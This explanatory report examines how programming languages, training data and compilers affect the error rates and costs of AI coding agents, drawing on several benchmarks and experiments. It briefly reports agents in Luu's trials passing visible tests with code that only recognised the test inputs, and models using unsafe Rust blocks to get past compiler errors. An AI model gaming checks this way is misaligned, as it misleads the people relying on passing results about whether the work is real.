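Wu and colleagues compared the test results of each version of a program with those of the previous version. They counted a step as "stuck" if some tests failed and the new version changed none of the results. Gemma had 1,196 stuck steps in OCaml. Stuck steps occurred in 71% of Gemma's OCaml problems and 15% of its Python problems, compared with 60% and 8% for Qwen.

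Most of Gemma's failed OCaml programs (92%) did not compile. In nearly a third of its stuck steps, it went back to a program it had already tried. On one problem it stayed stuck for 14 steps, switching between two earlier attempts with the same type errors, until it identified the actual error. After it fixed that error, the same algorithm passed every test. Gemma reached the 40-turn limit in 22 of its 100 OCaml runs and in none of its runs in the other languages, which probably explains much of its lower OCaml score.

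The stronger models had less of this trouble. GPT-5.5's first program was correct in 90 of the Python runs and failed in 27 of the OCaml runs. It took only 13 further stuck steps across all its OCaml problems.

Gemma also wasted tokens because it often kept rewriting programs that already passed every test. It did this in about a third of its Python and Rust problems but only 12% of its OCaml ones, so the habit had little to do with unfamiliar languages. In Python it used a median of 1,820 tokens to reach a correct program and another 3,628 afterwards. In 44 runs it had a correct program but never saw a passing test result, and in 43 of those it had never run the test script, although the prompt told it to. In one run it solved the problem on the second turn, then spent the rest of its time on comments and needless adjustments until it timed out. This waste raises the Python baseline, so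 Gemma's ratio of 1.44 probably understates how much harder OCaml was for it.

Agents also avoided the unfamiliar language by solving the problem in Python and then translating the solution. GPT-5.5 ran Python code on 27% of its OCaml problems, 19% of its Rust problems and 18% of its Java problems. On one hard problem, Sonnet spent 23 turns in Python finding the rule behind the answer, and its first OCaml program passed all 42 tests. Working in Python first may well have used fewer tokens overall, because it avoided a long struggle with the OCaml compiler.

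All of these results come from short, self-contained problems where the agent can see every test. Most professional work involves changing a large existing project, where the agent has to find the relevant code and may not have a test for the bug.

### Real issues in existing projects

SWE-bench Multilingual consists of 300 bug reports and feature requests from 42 open-source projects in nine languages, none of them Python. The agent receives the issue and a copy of the project as it stood before the fix. An issue counts as solved only if the agent's change passes the tests that came with the real fix and doesn't break the tests that already passed.

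The SWE-bench announcement reports that Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from early 2025, solved 43% of the tasks in a first test. It also gives 63% for SWE-bench Verified, whose tasks are all in Python, and concludes that language models are more proficient in Python. But the two benchmarks share no tasks, and people screened those in SWE-bench Verified for faults, so the choice of tasks could explain some of the 20-point difference.

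The newest full breakdown by language is in *SWE-Trail* (2026), a November study of how to collect training material for coding agents. It ran three variants of a model three times each, and the table compares the best variant with Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The last column combines the study's separate scores for C and C++, and for JavaScript and TypeScript, to match the older grouping.

| Language | Tasks | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Best variant in *SWE-Trail* |
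|---|---|---|---|
| Rust | 43 | 58% | 75% |
| Java | 43 | 53% | 73% |
| PHP | 43 | 49% | 72% |
| Ruby | 44 | 43% | 64% |
| JavaScript and TypeScript | 43 | 35% | 68% |
| Go | 42 | 31% | 37% |
| C and C++ | 42 | 29% | 69% |
| All | 300 | 43% | 66% |

Rust comes first in both columns, although many models did badly on it in single attempts. C and C++ move from last place to the middle, while Go hardly improves. Because the ranking changes this much between two models, it is weak evidence about the languages.

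The mix of projects matters at least as much. Of the Rust projects, Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved all five tasks from nushell but only two of seven from ruff. A third of the Go tasks come from one web server, Caddy, where the model solved two of 14. It scored 39% on the remaining Go tasks, eight percentage points above its overall Go score. The number of lines changed in a fix does not explain the order either, since the Rust fixes were longer on average.

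The C++ score is the least reliable because the SWE-bench site lists only 12 C++ tasks, 11 of them from a single text-formatting library, fmt. Each task is worth 8.3 percentage points. Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved four of the 12, or 33%, with a standard error of √(0.33 × 0.67 / 12), or nearly 14 points. The 95% interval runs from about 7% to 60%, which includes the model's score in every other language.

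Repeating runs on the same 12 tasks does little to fix this. The three variants in *SWE-Trail* scored 63.9%, 69.4% and 69.4% in C++, or 23, 25 and 25 successes in 36 runs each. The apparent improvement of 5.6 points comes from two additional successes. *SWE-Trail* rightly calls its breakdown descriptive.

Most of these differences have disappeared among the strongest current models. LLM Reference's *SWE-bench Multilingual*, a page that collects published scores, lists 96.6% for Claude Fable 5.2 in November 2026 and 89.5% for Claude Opus 5 in July. Neither figure is split by language, but the first limits how large a gap can be, because only about ten of the 300 tasks were unsolved. Even if all ten were in Go, the Go score would be 76%. The total is very weak evidence about C++, where the score would be 17% if all ten were in that language. Contamination may also have raised these scores,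 because the real fixes are public.

Multi-SWE-bench is larger. The published version, described in *Multi-SWE-bench* (2025), has 2,132 tasks in eight languages including Python, and 68 expert annotators helped select them and rate their difficulty. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Multi-SWE-bench* collects results for 82 combinations of agent and model, though only a third of the possible results exist. The open-source agent OpenHands ranks first, scoring 57% with Claude 3.7 Sonnet. In the lab's sample tasks, OpenHands appears only on Python tasks, and an adapted version, MopenHands, only on tasks in other languages. MopenHands with the same model is not among the top 35 entries, so it must have scored below 26%.

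That is a gap of more than 30 points between Python and the other languages for one model. The agent software may account for part of it, since many open-source agents of the time had Python support built into their code and needed adapting for other languages. Newer models have closed much of the gap. MiniMax M2.7 led LLM Stats' *Multi-SWE-Bench*, which covers the 1,632 tasks outside Python, with 52.7% in May 2026.

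Other repository benchmarks from 2026 do not establish which languages are hard. *RepoLaunch* (2026) tested agents on recent issues and found Java the easiest and Rust the hardest. *Multi-SWT-Bench* (2026) asked agents to write a test that reproduces a bug. In all 12 combinations of method and model, the success rate was above the overall rate for Python and below it for Go and C++. The best combination, which used Claude Opus 5, succeeded on only 52.5% of the C++ bugs, though the C++ tasks themselves may have been harder.

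*LoLBench* (2026) tests agents on long development tasks. They did better in Python, C/C++ and Rust than in the other languages. Only two of the tasks are in C#. Some agents solved both, and 20 of the 28 solved neither. Scores also depended on the agent software. Claude Opus 5 solved 32% of the Python tasks in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, but 8% in OpenCode, another coding agent. That 24-point gap is as large as many of the gaps between languages.

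### Endoh's test of Claude Code

Asking agents for the same new program in every language avoids the problem of unequal tasks. Yusuke Endoh did this in March 2026 in *Which Programming Language Is Best for Claude Code?* He helps maintain the Ruby language and asks readers to keep that bias in mind. He had Claude Code, running Claude Opus 4.6, write a much simplified version of Git, which records changes to files. The first phase covered starting a project, adding files, committing them and listing past commits. The second added four more commands, including one that shows differences between versions.

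He tested 13 languages, and tested Python and Ruby again with the type checkers mypy and Steep. He ran each of the 15 set-ups through both phases 20 times, for a total of 600 runs. The agents had the specification and the test script. The costs below are averages for the two phases together.

| Set-up | Typing | Cost | First phase | Second phase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ruby | dynamic | $0.36 | 33 s | 40 s |
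| Python | dynamic | $0.38 | 33 s | 42 s |
| JavaScript | dynamic | $0.39 | 36 s | 45 s |
| Go | static | $0.50 | 48 s | 54 s |
| Java | static | $0.50 | 64 s | 51 s |
| Rust | static | $0.54 | 54 s | 60 s |
| Perl | dynamic | $0.55 | 84 s | 46 s |
| Python with mypy | checked | $0.57 | 53 s | 73 s |
| OCaml | static | $0.58 | 81 s | 47 s |
| Lua | dynamic | $0.58 | 96 s | 47 s |
| Scheme | dynamic | $0.60 | 67 s | 64 s |
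| TypeScript | static | $0.62 | 70 s | 63 s |
| C | static | $0.74 | 65 s | 91 s |
| Haskell | static | $0.74 | 74 s | 100 s |
| Ruby with Steep | checked | $0.84 | 105 s | 82 s |

Dynamic languages check the types of values while the program runs, and static languages check them beforehand. Endoh summarizes his result as static languages being 1.4 to 2.6 times slower and more expensive, which holds against Ruby, Python and JavaScript. But Perl, Lua and Scheme are also dynamic, and all three cost more than Go, Java and Rust, so dynamic typing alone cannot explain why Ruby, Python and JavaScript cost less.

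Endoh points out that the first phase starts from an empty folder, where Rust and some other languages need configuration files while the top three need only one program file. This doesn't explain why Perl and Lua were slow in the first phase but about as quick as JavaScript in the second. The specification defines its own hash function (a way of turning a file's contents into a short identifier), and a commenter on the post suggested that Elixir has trouble imitating the fixed-width numbers of lower-level languages. The same difficulty could have slowed Perl, Lua and OCaml in the first phase, though nobody has tested this.

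Another commenter expected Elixir to win, citing AutoCodeBench, where it was Claude Opus 4's best language. Endoh had tried Elixir twice, and the runs cost $0.71 and $1.20, against $0.38 for Ruby in the same trials.

Only three of the 600 runs failed their tests, two in Rust and one in Haskell. Endoh said this might be coincidence, but noted that both languages are statically typed and have unusual concepts, such as Rust's ownership rules.

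### What was wrong with the Rust failures

The programmer Dan Luu examined the benchmark's code in August 2026 and found that one test ran the program at `../../minigit`, while the program was at `../minigit`. The test failed regardless of the program until the first Go agent created a link from the missing path to its own program. That test then ran the first Go program in every later run, whatever the language. The Rust runs that failed came before the link existed. When Luu scored the Rust programs properly, all of them passed.

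In one of the failed Rust runs, the agent reported that the tests were wrong, and it was probably right, given the missing file. Endoh thought this was a hallucination because every other Rust run had succeeded.

Luu also found that one test has a check that records a pass on both of its branches, so it never tests what it appears to test, and that many of the programs pass every test despite leaving out large parts of the specification. The pass counts are therefore almost no evidence of how often Claude Code makes mistakes in each language. The costs are less affected, because one broken path should not change the order of the 15 set-ups by much, but they measure the cost of passing a thin set of tests on a program of a few hundred lines.

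### Luu's decoder and document converter

Luu suspected that small tasks exaggerate the differences between languages. One widely cited comparison used problems that take about 109 tokens to solve in Clojure and 70 in J, a very terse language for working with tables of numbers. On problems that small, the results depend almost entirely on code length. He wanted tasks that require substantial work from the agent. Before looking at any results, he recorded that he was 95% sure the general advantage of dynamic languages would not hold up.

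His first task was a decoder for zstd, a widely used compression format. The agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's Codex, at medium and ultra effort. They worked from the published specification, without internet access and without seeing the tests. At medium effort, the dynamic languages did better as a group, with more correct programs at lower cost. Taken alone, these results would support Endoh's conclusion. At ultra effort, the results were mixed, but about two static languages did best, and the better results included more static than dynamic languages.

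The second task was to clone Pandoc, which converts documents between formats. This task was much larger than the decoder, and most of the ultra runs took more than 12 hours. Agents could see one set of tests, and Luu scored them on a second, hidden set. Neither dynamic nor static languages had a clear advantage. Obscure languages tended to do badly, and assembly did much worse than it had on the decoder.

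In both tasks, more popular languages tended to give more correct programs at lower cost. Luu describes the correlation on the decoder as weak to moderate and gives no coefficient. He also warns against drawing conclusions about any single language, because a score can depend on one peculiar mistake.

Clojure, for example, runs on the Java platform, where a byte holds a number from −128 to 127. Clojure's usual function for converting a number to a byte raises an error for anything from 128 to 255, and half of the possible values of the raw bytes a decoder handles fall in that range. At medium effort, 36 of 40 Clojure decoders failed tests because of this conversion, and at ultra effort 5 of 40 did. Another Clojure function, `unchecked-byte`, turns 200 into −56 instead of raising an error. Clojure did much better in the Pandoc task, which involves little work with raw bytes.

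A visible test would have exposed this bug, and the agent would have fixed it in a few turns. Because the tests were hidden, the agent failed the task, which reopens the kind of gap between languages that running and fixing code closes. The difference between the two effort settings suggests that an agent can often find such a bug itself if it works longer.

Visible tests have their own drawback, which is that agents can cheat on them. In early trials of the Pandoc task, several agents passed every visible test with code that recognized the test inputs and was useless for anything else. Telling the agents about the hidden tests lowered their scores on the visible tests and raised them on the hidden ones. Luu therefore rejects Wu and colleagues' argument that showing agents all the tests is realistic. Cheating was rare in Wu and colleagues' runs, so this objection matters less for their success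 rates on short problems than for applying those rates to larger programs. Luu also objects that their problems are toys and their models weaker than the current best. Their finding that OCaml costs more fits his results reasonably well, since OCaml is the least popular of their four languages.

Luu lists several weaknesses in his tests. Coding agents built most of the set-up, and he estimates that he had them fix more than 100 faults in it. Some language versions were years out of date, the Haskell instructions ruled out a standard library for handling bytes, and the first assembly agents wrote their programs in C and submitted the compiler's output. He expects that more faults remain, and he has not published the code. These problems would mostly distort the scores of particular languages. They cast less doubt on his main negative result, because a strong general advantage for dynamic languages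 should have shown up in both tasks at both settings.

In a third task, agents had to implement a complicated board game from rules that are ambiguous and sometimes wrong, and they scored about zero in every language.

The hidden tests also missed a class of errors that depends heavily on the language. C and C++ let a program read or write memory outside the area it has reserved, which can crash it or open a security hole. Safe Rust prevents this. A quick check of the Pandoc clones found memory faults in all of the C programs and all but one of the C++ programs. In one of them, a table cut off halfway through triggered a read outside the reserved memory. Luu thinks agents could find and fix many of these faults with little human effort, but the tokens would make the C and C++ versions cost much more than the Rust version.

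## How the amount of training code affects errors

Models did worse in obscure languages in most of these experiments. The usual explanation is that they have seen less code in those languages. Experiments support this most clearly for low-resource languages (those with little public code to train on), such as OCaml or Racket. This explanation accounts much less well for why two models that perform equally well in Python can perform very differently in another language.

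### What a model learns from more code

A language model learns by predicting each next token in existing text. After each round of predictions, training adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine its output, to make the right tokens more likely. A pattern that occurs in millions of files therefore affects the weights far more than one that occurs in a dozen.

Syntax is the easiest thing to learn from training code because every file contains it. Almost any Julia file shows that `end` closes a function. The names of built-in functions and their parameters appear less often. Python sorts a list in descending order with `sorted(arr, reverse=True)` and Julia with `sort(arr, rev=true)`, and a model that has seen little Julia may write the Python version. A function from a little-used library may appear in only a handful of files. The method for solving a problem is much the same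 in every language, so a model can learn from Python how to find the numbers that two lists share and then use the same method in Julia.

Models' errors in rare languages fit this account. In *Knowledge Transfer from High-Resource to Low-Resource Programming Languages for Code LLMs* (Cassano, Gouwar and colleagues, 2023), StarCoderBase, an open model with 15 billion parameters, wrote five Racket functions, and four had bugs. One used `char->integer` to read a digit, but that function returns a character's code, so the character 7 becomes the number 55. Another called an undefined function, `is-palindrome?`.

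Giagnorio, Martin-Lopez and Bavota (*No Resource, No Benchmarks, No Problem?*, 2026) tested models on Gleam and MoonBit, two languages so new that the models' training data contained almost no code in them. Syntax errors made up about two thirds of GPT-4o's failures in these languages and 90% of o3-mini's failures in Gleam. In established languages they typically made up less than 10% of failures, except in Java, where they made up about 30%. The models still solved some easy tasks in the new languages, such as computing the volume of a cube, because the body of that function is the same as in Java or Rust.

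### How much code there is

The leading AI companies do not publish their training data, so researchers have to estimate from public collections. One that anyone can inspect is The Stack v2, which draws on a public archive of source code. *StarCoder 2 and The Stack v2* (2024) gives its size by language, in gigabytes, after the removal of near-duplicate files and again in the final training set for the largest StarCoder2 model:

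| Language | Without near-duplicates | Final training set |
|---|---|---|
| JavaScript | 1,115 | 200 |
| Java | 548 | 200 |
| C++ | 354 | 211 |
| Python | 233 | 192 |
| Go | 55 | 26 |
| Lua | 34 | 15 |
| R | 22 | 19 |
| Rust | 16 | 12 |
| Julia | 6.1 | 1.8 |
| Haskell | 5.1 | 4.2 |

Python and Java look equal in the last column only because the StarCoder2 team cut Java and JavaScript to 200 GB each, to make the largest languages more balanced. The code files also exclude another 33 billion tokens of training data from notebooks, the documents in which data scientists mix code with text. At least half of those tokens were Python.

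The ranking of smaller languages by amount of code depends on how one counts. Giagnorio and colleagues found 981,000 public GitHub repositories for R and 517,000 for Lua. They conclude that popularity is not the only factor, since models do better in Lua than in R. But The Stack v2 dataset contains more Lua than R before the final filtering and less afterwards, so Lua may not be an exception to the pattern that models do better in languages with more training code.

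### What else comes with popularity

Giagnorio and colleagues translated the same 227 hard problems into nine languages and ran each model ten times on every problem. These are the pass@1 scores in percent:

| Language | GitHub repositories | GPT-4o | o3-mini | Qwen2.5-Coder 32B | Qwen 3 32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Python | 21.5 million | 77.7 | 88.9 | 70.6 | 70.0 |
| Java | 18.7 million | 59.3 | 86.4 | 72.6 | 64.7 |
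| R | 981,000 | 55.0 | 80.1 | 47.9 | 40.3 |
| Lua | 517,000 | 65.4 | 69.1 | 62.1 | 54.5 |
| Haskell | 155,000 | 53.8 | 84.0 | 31.6 | 27.0 |
| Julia | 81,000 | 52.4 | 73.2 | 48.4 | 44.8 |
| Racket | 22,200 | 32.3 | 52.1 | 33.0 | 28.2 |
| Gleam | 2,900 | 1.0 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| MoonBit | 400 | 0.9 | 1.1 | 0.9 | 0.9 |

The first seven languages rank in almost the same order by score, averaged over the four models, as by number of repositories. Only R and Lua, and Haskell and Julia, swap places, so the rank correlation is 0.93. Luu also found a positive, weak-to-moderate correlation between popularity and correct programs.

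A correlation like this doesn't show that the amount of code is the cause. Popular languages also have better documentation, more answered questions online and better tools, and AI companies put more work into them during post-training, which follows the first stage of training. *Agnostics* (Boruch-Gruszecki, Zi and colleagues, 2025) names post-training as a second cause of the gap. It needs carefully chosen examples and software that can run and check a model's programs. Both take experts in the language, who are hard to find for rare languages. A language with little code tends to lack all of these advantages, so only experiments that change the training can separate their effects.

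### Models trained on equal amounts of code

Yang, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Code*, trained 420 small models from scratch, each on a single language. They used seven languages (Python, Java, JavaScript, TypeScript, C#, Go and Rust), ten model sizes from 0.1 to 3.1 billion parameters, and six amounts of code from 2 to 64 billion tokens. For each language they then fitted the formula

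L(N, D) = (N_c / N)^α_N + (D_c / D)^α_D + L_∞

L is the loss, a measure of how badly the model predicts the next token in code it has not seen. N is the number of parameters in the model, and D is the number of tokens it trained on. The constants N_c and D_c set how large the first two terms are, and the exponents α_N and α_D set how fast these terms shrink as the model or the data grows. L_∞ is the loss that would remain with an unlimited model and unlimited data.

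For a mixture of all seven languages, Yang and colleagues estimate α_D at 0.69 and α_N at 0.22. Doubling the data then cuts the data term by 38% (2^−0.69 ≈ 0.62), while doubling the model size cuts the model term by only 14%. With one-fifteenth of the data, roughly the ratio of Rust to Python in the StarCoder2 training set, the data term would be more than six times as large. Each doubling of the data removes a smaller absolute amount of error than the one before, so extra code helps most where there is little of it.

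Python has the largest exponents of the seven languages, and Rust's are notably smaller. Yang and colleagues infer that Rust needs less data. That doesn't follow from the exponent alone, because a small exponent also means the loss falls slowly, and the constant D_c also matters. The remaining loss L_∞ is lowest for C#, followed by Java and Rust, Go, TypeScript, JavaScript and Python.

Python is the hardest of the seven languages to predict, but most models write the most correct programs in it. Loss is a poor guide to error rates across languages, probably because languages such as C# and Java contain many predictable tokens, like repeated type names, that lower the average loss without making programs more correct.

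Yang and colleagues also measured how much training on one language helps a model with another. They compared a model trained twice on the same 64 billion tokens of one language with a model trained on them once and then on 64 billion tokens of a second language. JavaScript's loss fell by 4.7% when TypeScript was the second language, and Rust's fell by 3% to 4% with any of the others. Python's rose slightly with every partner except Java. Java's fell by 21% with C#, which they attribute to the similarity of the two languages. But Java's loss fell by at least 6% with every partner, more than any other language's did with any partner, so the Java-only model may simply have turned out badly.

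Yang and colleagues trained models on 900 billion tokens of equivalent programs in seven languages. Every program in another language had a Python counterpart, so Python should have had at least as many programs as any other language. On the MultiPL-E tasks, the 7-billion-parameter model had pass@1 scores of 40% in TypeScript, 37% in C#, 36% in JavaScript, 34% in Python and 15% in Java. Python lost its usual lead, as expected if that lead comes from having more training data, but this doesn't explain Java's low score. When the researchers placed each program next to its translation in the training text, Java rose from 15% to 32% and Python fell from 34% to 26%, so the arrangement of the data can matter as much as the amount.

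### Adding code in rare languages

All seven of those languages are popular, but Cassano and colleagues worked on five that are much rarer. Training StarCoderBase for three more passes over all the existing public code in these languages barely improved its OCaml and Racket and made its Lua worse. The model had already been trained on that code, and there was little more to collect.

They then built new training examples by translation, using a method they call MultiPL-T. It starts with 22 million public Python functions and keeps about 133,000 that have a description and pass good model-written tests. StarCoderBase translates each function into the target language 50 times, or 100 times for OCaml. Most of the translations are wrong, so a conventional program converts the Python tests to the target language, and the method keeps only translations that pass them. This yields 37,000 to 48,000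 examples per language.

The table gives pass@1 on MultiPL-E, in percent. The smaller model scored 30.6% in Python, and the third column shows how much of the gap to that score the new examples closed.

| Language | StarCoderBase 15B, before and after | Share of gap to Python closed | Code Llama 70B, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| OCaml | 6.9 → 19.9 | 55% | 23.2 → 29.3 |
| Racket | 11.8 → 21.0 | 49% | 21.9 → 33.1 |
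| R | 10.2 → 17.3 | 35% | 23.0 → 28.5 |
| Julia | 21.1 → 35.2 | all | 41.9 → 44.5 |
| Lua | 26.6 → 31.0 | all | 41.7 → 44.9 |

Training examples helped only if they were both correct and new to the model. Training the 15B model on untested Racket translations left its score at 11.6%, no better than before. A smaller version of StarCoderBase scored the same whether it was trained on 1.4 million Lua functions or on the 48,000 left after near-duplicates were removed. Training that smaller model on the original Python functions, which were already in its training data, left its Python score at 15%.

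After the extra training, the 15B model's score on 14 new problems involving custom types and helper functions fell from 51% to 43% in OCaml, though it rose in Racket and Lua. Two experienced Racket teachers also marked the smaller model's Racket style slightly lower, at 85% instead of 90%. The training examples came from Python, and the programs more often used loops where a Racket programmer would use recursion.

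Further training on public code raised a model's scores in Gleam and MoonBit, where that code was new to the model. Giagnorio and colleagues trained the base version of Qwen2.5-Coder 32B, which only continues text, on all the recent code and documentation they could collect, 28 million tokens for Gleam and 14 million for MoonBit. They then gave it the ability to follow instructions by adding the difference in weights between the published instruction-following version and the original base version. On the HumanEval problems, the model's score rose from 6% to 56% in Gleam and from 11% to 51% in MoonBit, compared with 90% in Python. On the hard problems, it rose from below 1% to 26% in Gleam and 33% in MoonBit, compared with 71% in Python.

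Training on 28 million tokens of Gleam closed about 60% of its gap to Python on HumanEval. That is about 0.1 GB of data, roughly 1/2,000 of the Python in the StarCoder2 training set. Evidently, much of what the model needed was not specific to Gleam. Results on the hard problems were better for MoonBit with half as much data, possibly because MoonBit resembles Rust.

### Training and learning without a corpus

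Boruch-Gruszecki and colleagues improved models' code in rare languages without adding any training code in those languages. Their method, Agnostics, uses reinforcement learning: a model writes programs, a harness runs them, and training makes the model more likely to write programs like those that succeeded. As in Multi-LCB, the tests check only what a program prints for a given input, so adding a language takes a few lines of configuration that specify how to install and run it, plus some advice for the model if it barely knows the language. The model wrote 32 programs for each of 5,369 contest problems, and each program earned a reward of 1 if it passed every test and 0 otherwise.

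The table shows pass@1, in percent, on 499 other contest problems for two sizes of Alibaba's Qwen 3.

| Language | 4B, before | 4B, after | 8B, before | 8B, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lua | 11 | 23 | 11 | 25 |
| Julia | 10 | 22 | 9 | 25 |
| R | 10 | 15 | 9 | 19 |
| OCaml | 1 | 7 | 0 | 7 |
| Fortran | 0 | 15 | 0 | 17 |

Claude Sonnet 4 scored 6% in Fortran on the same problems, less than half the score of the small trained models. Before training, Qwen 3 4B wrote a correct Fortran program in only 0.09% of attempts. It had therefore already learned some Fortran, and the method could build on those few successes. In a sample of OCaml programs, the share with syntax errors fell from 55% to 35% after training, and the share that misused built-in functions from 60% to 32%. Some of the gain may come from practice with contest problems rather than with the language. Giving the models the same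 training in Python would separate the two effects.

*Selective Left-Shift* (Samaraweera, Supun and Perera, 2026) reports an experiment at WSO2, the company that develops Ballerina, a small language for connecting online services. Qwen 3 8B wrote programs and corrected them using compiler messages and failed tests. The model was then trained on the programs that eventually passed, and after that with reinforcement learning. Its Ballerina score on MultiPL-E rose by 45 points to 49.7% without any training examples written by people, and its Julia score rose by 25 points.

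Models can also learn a language while they work on a task. *Bridging the Knowledge Void* (Shen, Cheng et al., 2026) tested models on 155 HumanEval problems in Cangjie, a language Huawei released in June 2024. It compared single attempts with an agent that could search the official documentation and run code for up to 15 turns. With the agent, DeepSeek-V3.2 went from 3% to 63%, Qwen3-Max from 8% to 74% and Claude Sonnet 4.5 from 45% to 82%. Qwen3-Max reached 54% without the tools for running and submitting code, so for that model documentation alone made up for much of the missing training code, and feedback from running programs added another 20 points.

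In *Frontier Coding Agents Use Metaprogramming to Adapt to Unfamiliar Programming Languages*, Sharma, Thorat and Chopra (2026) tested six agents on four languages designed as puzzles or jokes, including Brainfuck, which has only eight commands, each a single symbol. The agents all score between 73% and 80% on SWE-bench Verified, but they solved between 11% (Kimi K2.5) and 99.7% (GPT-5.4) of the problems. The strongest agents often wrote Python programs that generated the Brainfuck code. When Sharma and colleagues forbade this, GPT-5.4 fell from 79 of 80 Brainfuck problems to 29, and Claude Opus 4.6 fell from 64 to 27. Claude Sonnet 4.6 solved 12 problems with or without written advice to use the method, but solved 64 when given a small library of Python helper functions.

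### Where the amount of code stops explaining the gap

Haskell is a better counterexample than Elixir to the idea that models make more errors in languages with less training code. Elixir ranked first in AutoCodeBench, but its problems there were easier than the Python ones. In the test by Giagnorio and colleagues, o3-mini scored five points lower in Haskell than in Python, while Qwen 3 32B scored 43 points lower on the same problems. OpenAI and Alibaba have access to the same public Haskell code. OpenAI may have used more of it, produced artificial examples or done more post-training, but outsiders can't tell which without published training data.

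Commercial models show a similar split in Rust. *Multi-LLM Orchestration for High-Quality Code Generation* (Chen, Qi and colleagues, 2025) tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet, GPT-4o and Grok 3 on the same 164 problems in Python and Rust. All three scored between 93% and 95% in Python, but they scored 79%, 70% and 84% respectively in Rust. The 14-point gap between GPT-4o and Grok 3 in Rust is about three standard errors. In Multi-LCB, too, the gap between Python and Rust depended mostly on the model.

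The amount of training code explains less of the gap between languages as a language becomes more common, and none of these experiments gives a single percentage for its share. Giagnorio and colleagues compared four models whose latest known training cut-off was around early 2024. MoonBit had seven repositories at that time, and the models averaged 1% on the hard problems in that language. They averaged 36% in Racket, which had 22,200 repositories, and 77% in Python, which had nearly a thousand times as many as Racket. Scores therefore rose almost as much over the first 22,000 or so repositories as over the next 21 million, and some of the later gain probably comes from the documentation, tools and post-training that accompany popularity. A strong model may perform equally well across popular languages. In Multi-LCB, GPT-OSS-120B did about equally well in Python and Rust, although The Stack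 v2 holds about fifteen times as much Python as Rust.

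## How type systems and compilers affect errors

There is less training code for Rust and OCaml than for Python, and their compilers are much stricter, so comparisons between languages tend to mix up the effects of training data and strictness. A strict compiler could raise or lower error rates. A rejected program counts as a failure if the model has only one attempt, but an agent can use the compiler's error messages to fix it.

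### What type checkers and Rust's ownership rules reject

A type is a kind of value, such as a number or a piece of text. A type checker works out the type of each expression and rejects a program that uses one type where another is required. The TypeScript function below completes a fragment from Mündler, He and colleagues (2025), in *Type-Constrained Code Generation with Language Models*, and should report whether a piece of text is a whole number:

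```typescript
function isInt(text: string): boolean {
  const num = Number(text);
  return !isNaN(num) && parseInt(num, 10) === num;
}
```

The second line converts the text to a number. `parseInt` expects text, so the type checker reports an error when it is given that number. Without the annotations `: string` and `: boolean`, the same function is JavaScript, and it runs because JavaScript converts the number back to text without a warning. It gives the right answers for "5", "5.5" and "abc", so with those three tests the program passes in JavaScript but counts as a compile error in TypeScript.

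The type error does point to a real bug, though. JavaScript converts a 1 followed by 21 zeros to the string `1e+21`, and `parseInt` reads only the leading 1, so the function wrongly reports that the number is not whole. The obvious repair, `parseInt(num.toString(), 10)`, satisfies the type checker but leaves the bug in place because it performs the same conversion explicitly.

Rust's compiler also checks types, and it adds rules about ownership. Every value has one owner, and Rust frees the value's memory when the owner goes out of scope. Assigning most values to a new variable, or looping over a list by value, moves ownership, and the old name can no longer be used. Code can also borrow a value through a reference. A value can have either many read-only references at once or a single reference that can change it, and no reference may outlive the value.

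*Generative Compilation* (Mündler-Sasahara, Venev et al., 2026) gives the example of a function that strips a header from a message. The function makes `tag` a reference to the first few characters of the message, deletes those characters, and then checks whether `tag` starts with "HIGH". Rust rejects the deletion because `tag` still refers to the text that is about to change. Making `tag` a separate copy fixes the error. The same steps work in Python because slicing a string produces a copy. In C, a pointer into the message would silently end up pointing to the wrong text.

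These rules are hard for a model because the line that breaks them can look fine by itself. In the example, the deletion is legal unless a later line uses `tag`. *AdaTrans* (2026), which describes a system for translating C to Rust, attributes models' trouble with ownership to this dependence on code elsewhere. It also describes a common workaround, in which models use raw pointers or `unsafe` blocks to avoid compiler errors. The program then compiles, but without the memory safety that was the reason for choosing Rust.

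### Two opposite predictions

When a model gets only one attempt, a compiler can reject a program that would have passed its tests, but it can't fix a wrong one. Strictness can therefore only lower pass@1, unless the annotations help the model write better code. The compile errors that small models make in Rust are consistent with this. Mündler and colleagues also cite a test on difficult Rust tasks in which 18% of the programs from OpenAI's o1-mini, 27% from Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 39% from DeepSeek R1 did not compile. All three models are now old.

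An agent can read the compiler's message and try again. The message arrives before the program runs, usually names a line, and doesn't depend on anyone having written a test. In *From LLMs to Agents in Programming* (2026), giving models a compiler cut undefined references (uses of a name that nothing defines) by 87% and syntax errors by about 75%. The messages for both kinds of error point directly to the fault. *Fixed or Deleted* (2026) found a similar benefit from a commercial checker that reports where code breaks a project's architecture rules. Agents given the checker's findings repaired 43 to 48 percentage points more of the defects that the researchers had planted in ten open-source projects.

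Neither experiment compares a typed language with an untyped one, so neither measures how much of an advantage typing gives. An agent working in Python also gets an error message with a line number when its program crashes. The typed language has an advantage only when the compiler reports an error that a test run would have missed, or reports it sooner or more clearly.

### Steering each token by type

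Mündler and colleagues tried to get the benefit of a type checker without a second attempt by applying the type rules while the model writes. A model gives every possible next token a probability, and the surrounding software draws one. In type-constrained generation, a checker then tests whether the code so far, including the new token, could still become a complete program without type errors. If it couldn't, the checker sets that token's probability to zero and the software draws again.

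After writing the function above as far as `parseInt(num`, CodeLlama 34B, an open model from Meta, continued with `, 10)`, which is correct syntax but gives `parseInt` a number. The software searches for operations that lead from the type it has (number) to the type it needs (text). Calling `.toString()` is one, so the software allows it, and CodeLlama then chose it. An ordinary compiler cannot do this because it would reject almost any unfinished program. The researchers had to write more than 11,000 lines of Python to cover part of TypeScript.

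"Type-Constrained Code Generation with Language Models" tested six open models on TypeScript versions of HumanEval and MBPP, using a type checker during generation to block code that could not be well-typed. The number of programs with compile errors fell from 292 to 94 on HumanEval and from 248 to 117 on MBPP. Average pass@1 rose much less, from 57.5% to 59.3% on HumanEval and from 60.1% to 61.9% on MBPP, because most of the programs that now compiled were still wrong. The gain was larger when the models had to repair programs that did not compile. On HumanEval, pass@1 for repair rose from 12% to 21% for the smallest model and from 65% to 71% for the best one.

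Mündler and colleagues handled the TypeScript features their implementation doesn't support in a way that favours their method. They kept every program that compiled without constraints and used constrained generation only to replace the others. A program that doesn't compile already scores zero, so replacing it can't lower the score, and some of the gain may come from having a second attempt.

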